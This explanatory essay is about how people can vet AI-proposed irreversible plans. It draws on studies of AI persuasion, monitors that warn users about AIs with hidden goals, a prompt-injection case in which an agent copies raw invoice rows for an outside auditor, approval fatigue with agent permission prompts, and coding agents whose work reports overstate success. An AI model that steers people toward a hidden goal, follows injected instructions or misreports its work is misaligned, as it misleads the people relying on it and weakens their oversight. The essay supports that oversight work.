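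People still have to judge whether a formal proof uses the right definitions and states the right problem. In autumn 2026, five physicists examined OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. The written version ran to 1,147 pages (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*), but the committee did not have to check the logic line by line because there was also a Lean version. In early November, the members were checking whether the Lean version's definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, as they explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026).

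The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Douglas and colleagues wrote later that month that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." A reader who had seen only that Lean accepted the first theorem could correctly believe that theorem without knowing whether OpenAI's claim had been proved.

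These five specialists worked in a field with established definitions. A town council has no standard definition of a safe reservoir, and a proposer that writes its own could choose one that is easy to satisfy. Someone other than the proposer should therefore write the statement to be proved, preferably before the proposer starts on the proof. The veto holder can then concentrate on the statement and its definitions and let the computer check the proof.

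### What no proof covers

Suppose an AI proves that water will never flow over the top of its proposed dam, given certain figures for rainfall and rock strength and certain equations for how water moves. A computer can confirm that the conclusion follows from these assumptions, but not that the rock is as strong as assumed or that the equations include everything that matters. Any claim about effects in the world depends on a model, which may be wrong.

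*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) divides the ways a safety argument can fail into errors of calculation, model and theory. A calculation error destroyed a Mars probe in 1999, when one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test made a modelling error. They understood the relevant physics but left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on a faulty theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. Machine-checking can nearly eliminate calculation errors. It would not have corrected Kelvin's estimate, and it would have helped the bomb's designers only if somebody had thought to include lithium-7 in the model.

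A report that puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion is therefore giving the risk on the assumption that its argument is sound. Write X for the disaster, A for "the argument is sound" and ¬A for "the argument is flawed". The full risk is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A).

Ord and colleagues assumed a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. Multiplied together, these add one in a million to the risk, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. They considered a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw optimistic. They cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if all journals faced the scrutiny that the top ones do. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction.

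A safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk that the collider would create a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error in the argument would be about 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk. The argument did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. The collider had been running for five years before anyone corrected this. The corrected risk was still tiny, so the conclusion held despite the flaw, as with the eleven mathematics papers. The formula therefore needs estimates of both how likely the argument is to fail and how likely disaster is if it does.

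Ord and colleagues argue that if an estimate close to zero has an unknown flaw, the true risk could be much higher than stated but only slightly lower. They argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe, but there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as risky. That defense isn't available for a plan with a known route to disaster.

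The formula can change the decision in the running example, where approval requires the chance of a bad plan to be no more than 0.01. Suppose the dossier contains a safety argument that puts this chance at 0.001. The veto holder thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 30% chance that the plan is bad if it is. The total is

0.001 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.016,

so the veto holder should refuse. A more impressive figure from the proposer would not help. Even if the argument put the risk at zero, the total would still be 0.015.

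A second argument for the plan's safety would help if its flaws were independent of the first one's. With the same 5% chance of a flaw in each, both would be flawed 0.25% of the time, and the total would drop to about 0.002. But two arguments from the same proposer may well rely on the same model. If half of each argument's chance of a flaw comes from that model, the total is about 0.009, which only just meets the requirement.

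## Persuasion experiments: which ways of presenting a case move people most

Much of a dossier will be prose that no computer can check, and its effect on the reader depends partly on its length and how it is presented. Researchers have measured this effect by asking people what they think of a policy before and after an AI argues for it. In these experiments, the AI persuaded people largely by making many factual claims very quickly, and people seemed to respond more to the number of claims than to whether they were true.

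### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers filed their plans for all four before collecting data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

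All the human persuaders except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the stances everyone would argue for and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
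|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI also did better with people who started out opposed. Of those, 48% supported the stance after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a professional canvasser.

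The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages made much more difference. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters (an estimated difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way). The restricted AI wrote as well as before and kept people talking for as many turns, but it was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one.

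### More claims, less accuracy

The limits on length and speed reduced the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. Their sense of being understood fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Once the analysis adjusted for the number of claims, there was no longer a detectable difference between AI and human persuaders.

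That is good evidence that claims matter, but the experiment changed length, speed and claim count together, so we can't separate their effects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger project, varied the style of argument directly. In it, 19 AI models talked to 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues, and each model was given one of eight strategies at random. Concentrating on facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to moral values did less well, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

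Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was asked to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and strategy, the AI made 22 claims per conversation and about 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims in one of the most persuasive conversations, and about one in an average conversation.

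The inaccuracies don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce more facts also produces less reliable ones. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

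Expertise and citations may not protect a veto holder from being persuaded by a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with an AI's help, and judged whether the sources it cited supported its answer. When the AI was right and they had been wrong, they switched to its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When the AI was wrong and they had been right, they switched 8% of the time without a supporting citation and 65% of the time with one. The physicians' overall accuracy rose from 71% to 83% with AI help because the AI was usually right. But a veto holder needs to catch the case in which it is wrong, and a citation that looked supportive made that harder. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*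 (2026), adding explanations to an AI's predictions also made people rely on it more, largely when the prediction was wrong.

### Whether shorter or fixed text helps

A mild length limit may achieve very little as a defence against AI persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied conversations in which an AI argues against a conspiracy theory that the person believes, removing one feature of the conversation at a time. Telling the AI to be brief cut its output from 1,226 words to 588 without detectably weakening the effect. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version and 13.8 in the short one. Only removing the facts and reasoning made a clear difference, cutting the fall to 3.8 points.

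These results are easier to reconcile with the debating experiments if the number of claims matters more than the number of words. The brief AI dropped pleasantries first and still made about 18 claims, roughly a third fewer than the standard version's 26. The slowed AI in the debating experiments lost two thirds of its claims, which reduced persuasion by 4.2 points. If equal proportional cuts have equal effects, as they roughly do across the 13 groups, losing a third should reduce persuasion by about 1.5 points. Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of six points or more, so their experiment rules out a large benefit from halving the length but not a small one.

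Replacing a live conversation with a fixed text reduces persuasion by a similarly modest amount. In their second experiment, a single message written for the individual kept an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect. In the 2025 political experiments, conversation was 41% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message for one model and 52% more for another, so the fixed message kept 71% and 66% of the effect. The message's short length could explain some of that gap. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference between a chatbot and a single AI message among 915 US adults, but couldn't establish that the two were equally effective. A fixed text might therefore remove up to about a third of a conversation's persuasive effect.

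There is less evidence on the effect of time, and none of these experiments varied reading time on its own. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments. This happened about as often with time pressure as without it, but their estimates were further off when they were hurried.

There is better evidence that persuasion fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is less reassuring for an irreversible plan than for opinions on public policy, which people can revise. An approval given on the day of the conversation would still stand after the belief behind it had faded.

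### Warning the reader

If shorter, fixed text still persuades, readers could be warned, but general warnings have a poor record. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 people choose an ebook to keep, after randomly marking a fifth of the catalogue for promotion. Among people using an ordinary search page that put promoted books near the top, 22% chose one, compared with 61% of those using an AI that actively recommended them. Telling people in advance that the AI would promote some books, and labelling those books "Sponsored", lowered the share to 56%, a difference that could have been chance.

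In one experiment, disclosing a chatbot's instructions reduced its persuasive effect more than disclosing that it was an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. A prominent label identifying it as an AI had no meaningful effect, which is unsurprising because nearly everyone already knew. When people also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose, its effect fell from 12.6 points to 6.3. In the conspiracy experiments, telling people only that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference.

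A veto holder already knows that the proposer wants approval, so a reminder is unlikely to add much. Including the AI's instructions in the dossier might add more and takes little effort, though they would not reveal an aim the AI had acquired some other way.

The most effective warnings came from a second AI that followed the conversation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people four decisions to make with an AI's help: whom to hire, which files a coding assistant could open, which strategy to pitch to a board, and where to invest. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal that conflicted with the person's interests. For half the participants, a "warden" model read each exchange and could send the person a private note explaining what looked suspicious and suggesting what to do. It couldn't block anything or talk to the other AI.

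The AI with a hidden goal got its way 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The drop was between 38 and 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios, but only 19 in the hiring decision, where it was not statistically significant. When the AI was honest, people made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden than without one, and the warden sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of trade-offs for steering.

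That would be a good trade for a veto holder facing the stakes in the running example. Suppose the nine good plans in ten come from honest advisers and the bad one comes from an adviser with a hidden goal. Per decision, the warden's false alarms would lose about 0.9 × 0.086 × 1 ≈ 0.08 in benefits from good plans, while its successful warnings would prevent about 0.1 × 0.35 × 99 ≈ 3.5 in losses from bad ones.

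Agreement after a warden's notes would still not be enough to approve on. Even if honest advice had always succeeded without a warden, it would have succeeded 91.4% of the time with one, compared with 30.4% for dishonest advice. People who saw the notes would therefore have been at most 0.914/0.304 ≈ 3 times as likely to agree with an honest adviser as with a dishonest one. Without a warden, the ratio is at most 1.5. The veto holder needs a ratio of eleven, so feeling convinced at the end of such a conversation is weak evidence that the plan is good.

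Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulations in which AI models played the decision-maker. A warden much weaker than the AI it watched was nearly as useful as a strong one. The AI with a hidden goal succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% with a weak warden, and 10.8% with a strong one. Notes that explained the problem worked much better than bare alerts. Both results would be useful to a veto holder without access to an AI as capable as the proposer, but the simulated people followed the warden's advice more closely than the real participants did.

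A second experiment with real people supports the same conclusion. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate monitor on 150 people using an AI to plan a trip and prepare a work presentation. Alerting people when a suspicious message appeared reduced how often they followed the AI's slanted recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. Neither briefing people beforehand nor requiring them to write a response to each alert helped significantly. Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves, so the alerts seem to have helped people who had not learned to spot manipulation.

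Both monitors looked for manipulative behaviour in the conversation. The warden, for example, had instructions to watch for false urgency, suspicious claims and growing pressure. A calm case built from carefully selected true facts would show few of these signs, so a warden can supplement checking the claims but can't replace it.

### Limiting the proposer's case

None of these experiments involved a dossier or an irreversible plan. Most participants were laypeople with little at stake, giving opinions on policy questions, many of which have no agreed right answer. A veto holder may have staff, weeks to read and a reputation to lose. The rules that follow are inferences from the experiments, and nobody has tested them on real approvals.

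A limit on the proposer's case should apply to claims as well as words, since an AI can shorten its text and keep most of its claims. Suppose the town council considering the larger reservoir has engineers who need half an hour to check each claim against a source record. They would need 18.5 hours for 37 claims and six hours for 12. With the shorter case, the council could have every claim checked before any member reads the case, which matters because readers in the experiments were bad at noticing which claims were false.

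The limit can make it harder for an honest proposer to change a mistaken reader's mind, because that also depends on facts, as the conspiracy experiments showed when the AI had to argue without them. If the council allows only 12 claims, the case might leave out the effect on the town's wells. The limit also gives the proposer a reason to select the 12 facts that most favour its plan. The council can reduce both dangers by writing the questions that the case must answer, and by exempting known risks and failed tests from the limit. The engineers should still have access to the full records and be free to choose which ones to sample.

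The case should also be a fixed text, with questions and answers in writing. This may directly reduce persuasion only modestly, but it has considerable practical advantages. Every council member reads the same words, the engineers can check each new answer as a further claim, and whoever prepares the red-team briefing knows exactly what to answer. A member who has misunderstood the plan may not find out as quickly as in conversation. Letting the engineers talk to the AI and report what they learn, with supporting records, would partly make up for this.

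The argument for a waiting period is weaker. More than half of the initial effect might wear off over a month, but the experiments don't show whether people reconsidered or forgot, and good reasons may fade as fast as bad ones. The council should therefore have the checked claims in front of it when it votes, and use the delay to run tests that could change its decision. If the dam might fail within weeks, a month would be too long, but the council could still avoid voting on the day it first reads the case.

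## Approval experiments and usage records: what people let AI agents do

The persuasion experiments measured what people believed after hearing an AI's case. A veto holder also has to act on that belief by approving or refusing. People now make such decisions many times a day for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer and ask permission before certain actions. Most of these decisions are small, and many are reversible, but they show how people respond when an AI asks for approval. In several experiments, researchers planted bad requests, so they know which approvals were mistakes.

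### A permitted step that completes a forbidden plan

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note containing an attacker's hidden instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent may send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, even though sending the file would break the user's restriction.

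In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better approval screen would help people catch such cases. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one of four screens and 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions. The simplest screen briefly described the action. A more detailed one added the exact file and recipient, and a third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

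The remaining screen combined the same facts as the log into a description of what would happen. For the invoices, volunteers read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The description didn't mention that this broke the rules, so the volunteers still had to compare it with the instructions.

| Screen | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Factor | Median time (seconds) |
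|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 1.7 | 16 |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 2.1 | 23 |
| Details, instructions and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 2.7 | 39 |
| Same facts, with stated consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 3.6 | 33 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The further drop in bad approvals, from 32.5% to 24.2%, is uncertain. After adjusting for the type of task, its length and the order of the requests, Hossain and colleagues estimated the drop at 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer bad approvals to 3.8 points more. They did not register their analysis in advance, and only 20 people used each screen.

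People shown the stated consequence also refused 17 of the 120 good requests, compared with 15 for people shown the log and 10 for those shown the short description. These extra refusals matter little at the stakes in the running example, where moving from the short description to the stated consequence would lose about 0.05 per plan in refused good plans and prevent about 3.1 in losses from bad ones.

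As before, the factor compares the approval rates for good and bad requests, and even the best screen's 3.6 falls well short of eleven. Someone who judged plans as well as that group did would average

0.9 × 0.858 − 0.1 × 0.242 × 99 ≈ −1.6

per plan, and would do better to refuse everything.

Stating the consequence instead of showing the log made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such violations in each case. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too compressed for these violations and that people may need to see the derivation step by step. The numbers are small, but a large plan is likely to contain many chains like this.

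### Where the stated consequence comes from

The volunteers saw only correct statements. Nobody has tested whether people would notice a wrong one, and Hossain and colleagues warn that a confidently stated error could cause the overreliance they want to prevent.

Their statements come from a software monitor that records the agent's actions and tracks which files derive from which. The monitor does not use the agent's own account, which might be inaccurate. In a separate test on 120 violations, it flagged 107, missed seven, and reported too little evidence to judge the other six.

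The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small AI models under attack, this reduced runs with a completed violation from 110 of 240 to 13, and completed legitimate tasks from 214 of 240 to 206. The monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps when it had the user's own restrictions, but only 30, with more false alarms, when it didn't. A veto holder and any software working on their behalf will have the same difficulty detecting violations if the veto holder hasn't written down what a plan must not do.

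### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and that the prompts led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an acceptance rate of 97%. By August 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

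A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

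These testers' approval multiplied the odds that a command was safe by at most 1/0.864, or about 1.16, and only if they never refused a safe command. After 50 prompts that limit was about 1.05, so an approval was almost no evidence that a command was safe.

Anthropic's automated checker, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so the checker and testers together would have stopped 943.

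The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad command. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment for the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, some of the decline over a session could come from differences between testers, since those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

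Anthropic also had an interest in the result. The announcement that included these figures said auto mode would become the default for most individual and team customers, and promoted it as a way to get more work out of the agent. Like the prosecutor in the persuasion model, Anthropic chose the test. It planted clearly dangerous commands, the kind of action it had built auto mode to block. This choice casts more doubt on the comparison between people and software than on the finding that people missed most of the commands, since clearly dangerous commands should have been easy for people to catch too.

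Some of Anthropic's other statements go against its interest. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The earlier post reports that Anthropic's checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had already agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has asked the agent to tidy a set of code changes, but has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An approval of an irreversible plan should therefore list the irreversible actions it covers, and the proposer should have to ask again before taking any others.

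That checker also receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to influence the checker toward a bad decision. The checker did worse when Anthropic included both the explanations and the results of the agent's actions.

### Why people reject plans more often than prompts

Claude Code can also present a whole plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That may well be right, since plans come at a natural pause and describe the work in terms the user cares about, while a request to run a command interrupts the work and may be hard to read.

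But the gap could have other causes. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands. Rejecting a plan is also an easy way to ask for a different approach, because the agent will write another. A user who thinks of an extra feature while reading may reject a sound plan.

The 39% rejection rate does not show how many of the rejected plans were bad or how many of the approved ones were good. Users who rejected 39% of plans at random would produce the same figure and get no protection from it. Anthropic planted dangerous commands among the prompts but reported no similar test with plans. The figure does show that people working with an AI will often say no to it, at least when saying no has little downside for them.

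Experienced users seem to rely less on approval in advance. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent work unattended for longer but also interrupted it more often. This is a sensible way to supervise work that can be undone.

### Clearer records and false confidence

If people miss problems because an agent's record is long and tedious, a clearer record ought to help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using an agent that looks things up on the web. In their first study, 12 people asked it how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. For six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six noticed.

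The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unmet or unknown, stated the agent's assumptions, and linked everything to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants judged answers with and without it. With the display, they spotted wrong answers in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, but their accuracy barely changed, rising from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was also higher with the display, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale. With so few people, the true effect on confidence could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

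In an earlier comparison from the same project, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the process and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed. A sensible sequence of steps is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

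By contrast, people's confidence in Hossain and colleagues' experiment matched their accuracy slightly better with the stated consequence than with the log. One possible reason for the difference is that the stated consequences were always correct, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ticked a requirement whenever the agent's record listed it as met, even if the record was wrong. Two small studies can't settle this, but a veto holder has good reason to ask who ticked the items on a checklist.

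People can also do a lot of checking without testing the thing that matters. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people as they oversaw AI agents. Those who missed a hidden defect had often run tests and inspected the output, but had not produced the evidence that would have exposed it. Participants' confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success in finding defects varied a lot. A veto holder therefore needs more than a list of completed checks. For each serious way the plan could fail, the dossier should name the check that would reveal it.

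### Committing to a view before seeing the advice

Another approach changes what people do before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click to request the advice.

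When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 64% of those who immediately saw its advice followed it, compared with 48% under the other three designs combined. Those three didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first caused the improvement. On the same questions, people without AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% under the three designs.

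Yan (2026) tested the effect of deciding first more directly in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In six of the scenarios, the AI's advice contained a deliberate mistake. One group recorded a choice before seeing the advice, and another saw the advice along with the scenario.

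| | Decided first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Followed misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right answer despite misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Right answer after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Deciding first might have made people too stubborn to accept good advice. The small difference in the last row could have been chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate loss. Yan hadn't preregistered the analysis, and the two groups' procedures differed slightly after the advice appeared. Still, people who decided first were 2.5 times as likely to agree fully with the AI when its advice was good as when it was bad, compared with only 1.4 times for the others. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found a similar benefit in two experiments on legal judgements, where people's verdicts were closer to the testimony when they gave them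 before receiving mistaken AI support.

Other ways of making people stop and think have a mixed record. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which three such measures all failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested such measures on AI plans for writing tasks, with faults planted in some of the plans. They asked some of their 214 participants to identify an assumption behind a step and others to say what would happen if a key step failed. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

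People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than those who imagined a failure, but did not differ reliably from the control group. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the difference was in the other direction, with the assumptions group giving accurate feedback less often than the control group. Their participants had read and rated the AI's plan and draft before they saw the questions. Yan's participants recorded a view before the AI could influence it, which may be why deciding first worked better. The same concern applies to Schulman's quiz, which would come after the AI had taught the approver.

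### Approving one large plan

A veto holder who makes only one decision a year could still develop approval fatigue if the dossier requires many smaller approvals. If a town council has to initial 200 separate assumptions about its new reservoir, the last hundred initials may mean as little as the testers' late approvals. Software or staff should settle the routine items so that the council can concentrate on the few that could change its vote.

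The council would also have more at stake than a volunteer on a 20-minute task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, how much people over-rely on automated advice seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable they are. Council members who have to answer to flooded-out residents might be more careful than the testers. But half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were bad, while the veto holder in the running example expects only one plan in ten to be bad. People who rarely see bad requests may become less alert to them. None of these experiments measured which effect is stronger.

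Stated consequences are harder to carry over from the experiment. Hossain and colleagues' monitor could trace the invoice rows because the agent had already copied them. A plan that hasn't started has no such history, so any statement of its consequences is a forecast. The council could get closer to the experiment by approving the surveys and the dam first, then voting separately on the irreversible step of closing the gates and flooding the valley. By then, its engineers would have records of what the builders did and how the rock behaved. But the town would also have paid for a dam, making refusal much more expensive, so a separate vote works best when the preparation is cheap.

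The council can't commit to a view of a plan it hasn't seen, but it can write down beforehand what no plan may do. Its engineers can also estimate the effect on the town's wells from the original survey data before they read the AI's case. If their figure differs sharply from the AI's, the council has a specific disagreement to investigate. If the figures match, that is better evidence than the engineers' approval of a number they had already read.

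## Audits of AI-written reports: whether the proposer may write the summary

A council whose engineers have made their own estimate for the wells still has to judge the rest of the dossier, and most members will read only a summary of it. The AI that made the plan could write that summary in seconds. Coding agents already do something similar when they finish a job. They write a work report on what they did and found, and developers often read it instead of the changes themselves. Software also logs every command the agents run, so researchers can compare the reports with what happened.

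### False claims in work reports

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. They compared each report with the records from before the agent wrote it. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and more than one in 100 of those. They did not count a claim as unsupported merely because the agent had run no test.

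To see what kinds of claims go wrong, they separately studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported.

| Category | Share of disputed claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent added four task files to the existing six and reported 14 |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was in a code change that had gone through an hour before the fix existed |
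| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the work to the wrong place |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for silence without ruling out the others |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit two categories.

Overstated success is probably the most common error because an agent has a direct record of its edits and test results but has to infer from them whether the job is done. The 225 tests in the table did pass. Yang and colleagues also cite a suggestion that training rewards coding agents more for finishing a task than for reporting on it accurately. But the way they collected the cases may have raised the share of overstated success, because a user is likely to complain if the program still fails but may never notice a wrong explanation of the bug if the program works.

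In one case, a user asked an agent to fix errors about missing tables in a database. The agent added code to create the tables at start-up and reported that this ensured they would exist before the rest of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent rechecked its code only after the user objected. The code had discarded every block of database instructions because each one began with a comment, so it never created any tables.

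A reviewer who compared that report with the code would have found the new lines where the agent said they were. To catch the mistake, somebody had to check the outcome, for example by starting the server and listing its tables. In an accurate report, the agent would have claimed only that it had added the code and had not yet tested it. Yang and colleagues recommend that any claim of success include what the claim is about, the conditions under which the agent checked it, the record that supports it, and what remains unchecked.

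Mistakes like this are usually quick to fix in software. In the cases Yang and colleagues followed, the median recorded response and execution time for dealing with a disputed claim was less than six minutes. A council that relied on a similar claim about a reservoir might not discover the mistake until after it had flooded the valley.

### Software that checks the claims

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses the AI model GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the records. They tested it on 2,356 claims that they had already labelled. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. It scored 93.06% on macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for both kinds of claim. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught only 60% of them and scored 80.42%.

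FaithDetector therefore let faithful claims through at about 7.5 times the rate of unfaithful ones, compared with 2.4 times for the simpler request. About 3% of the claims it let through were still unfaithful. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share some of its errors, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

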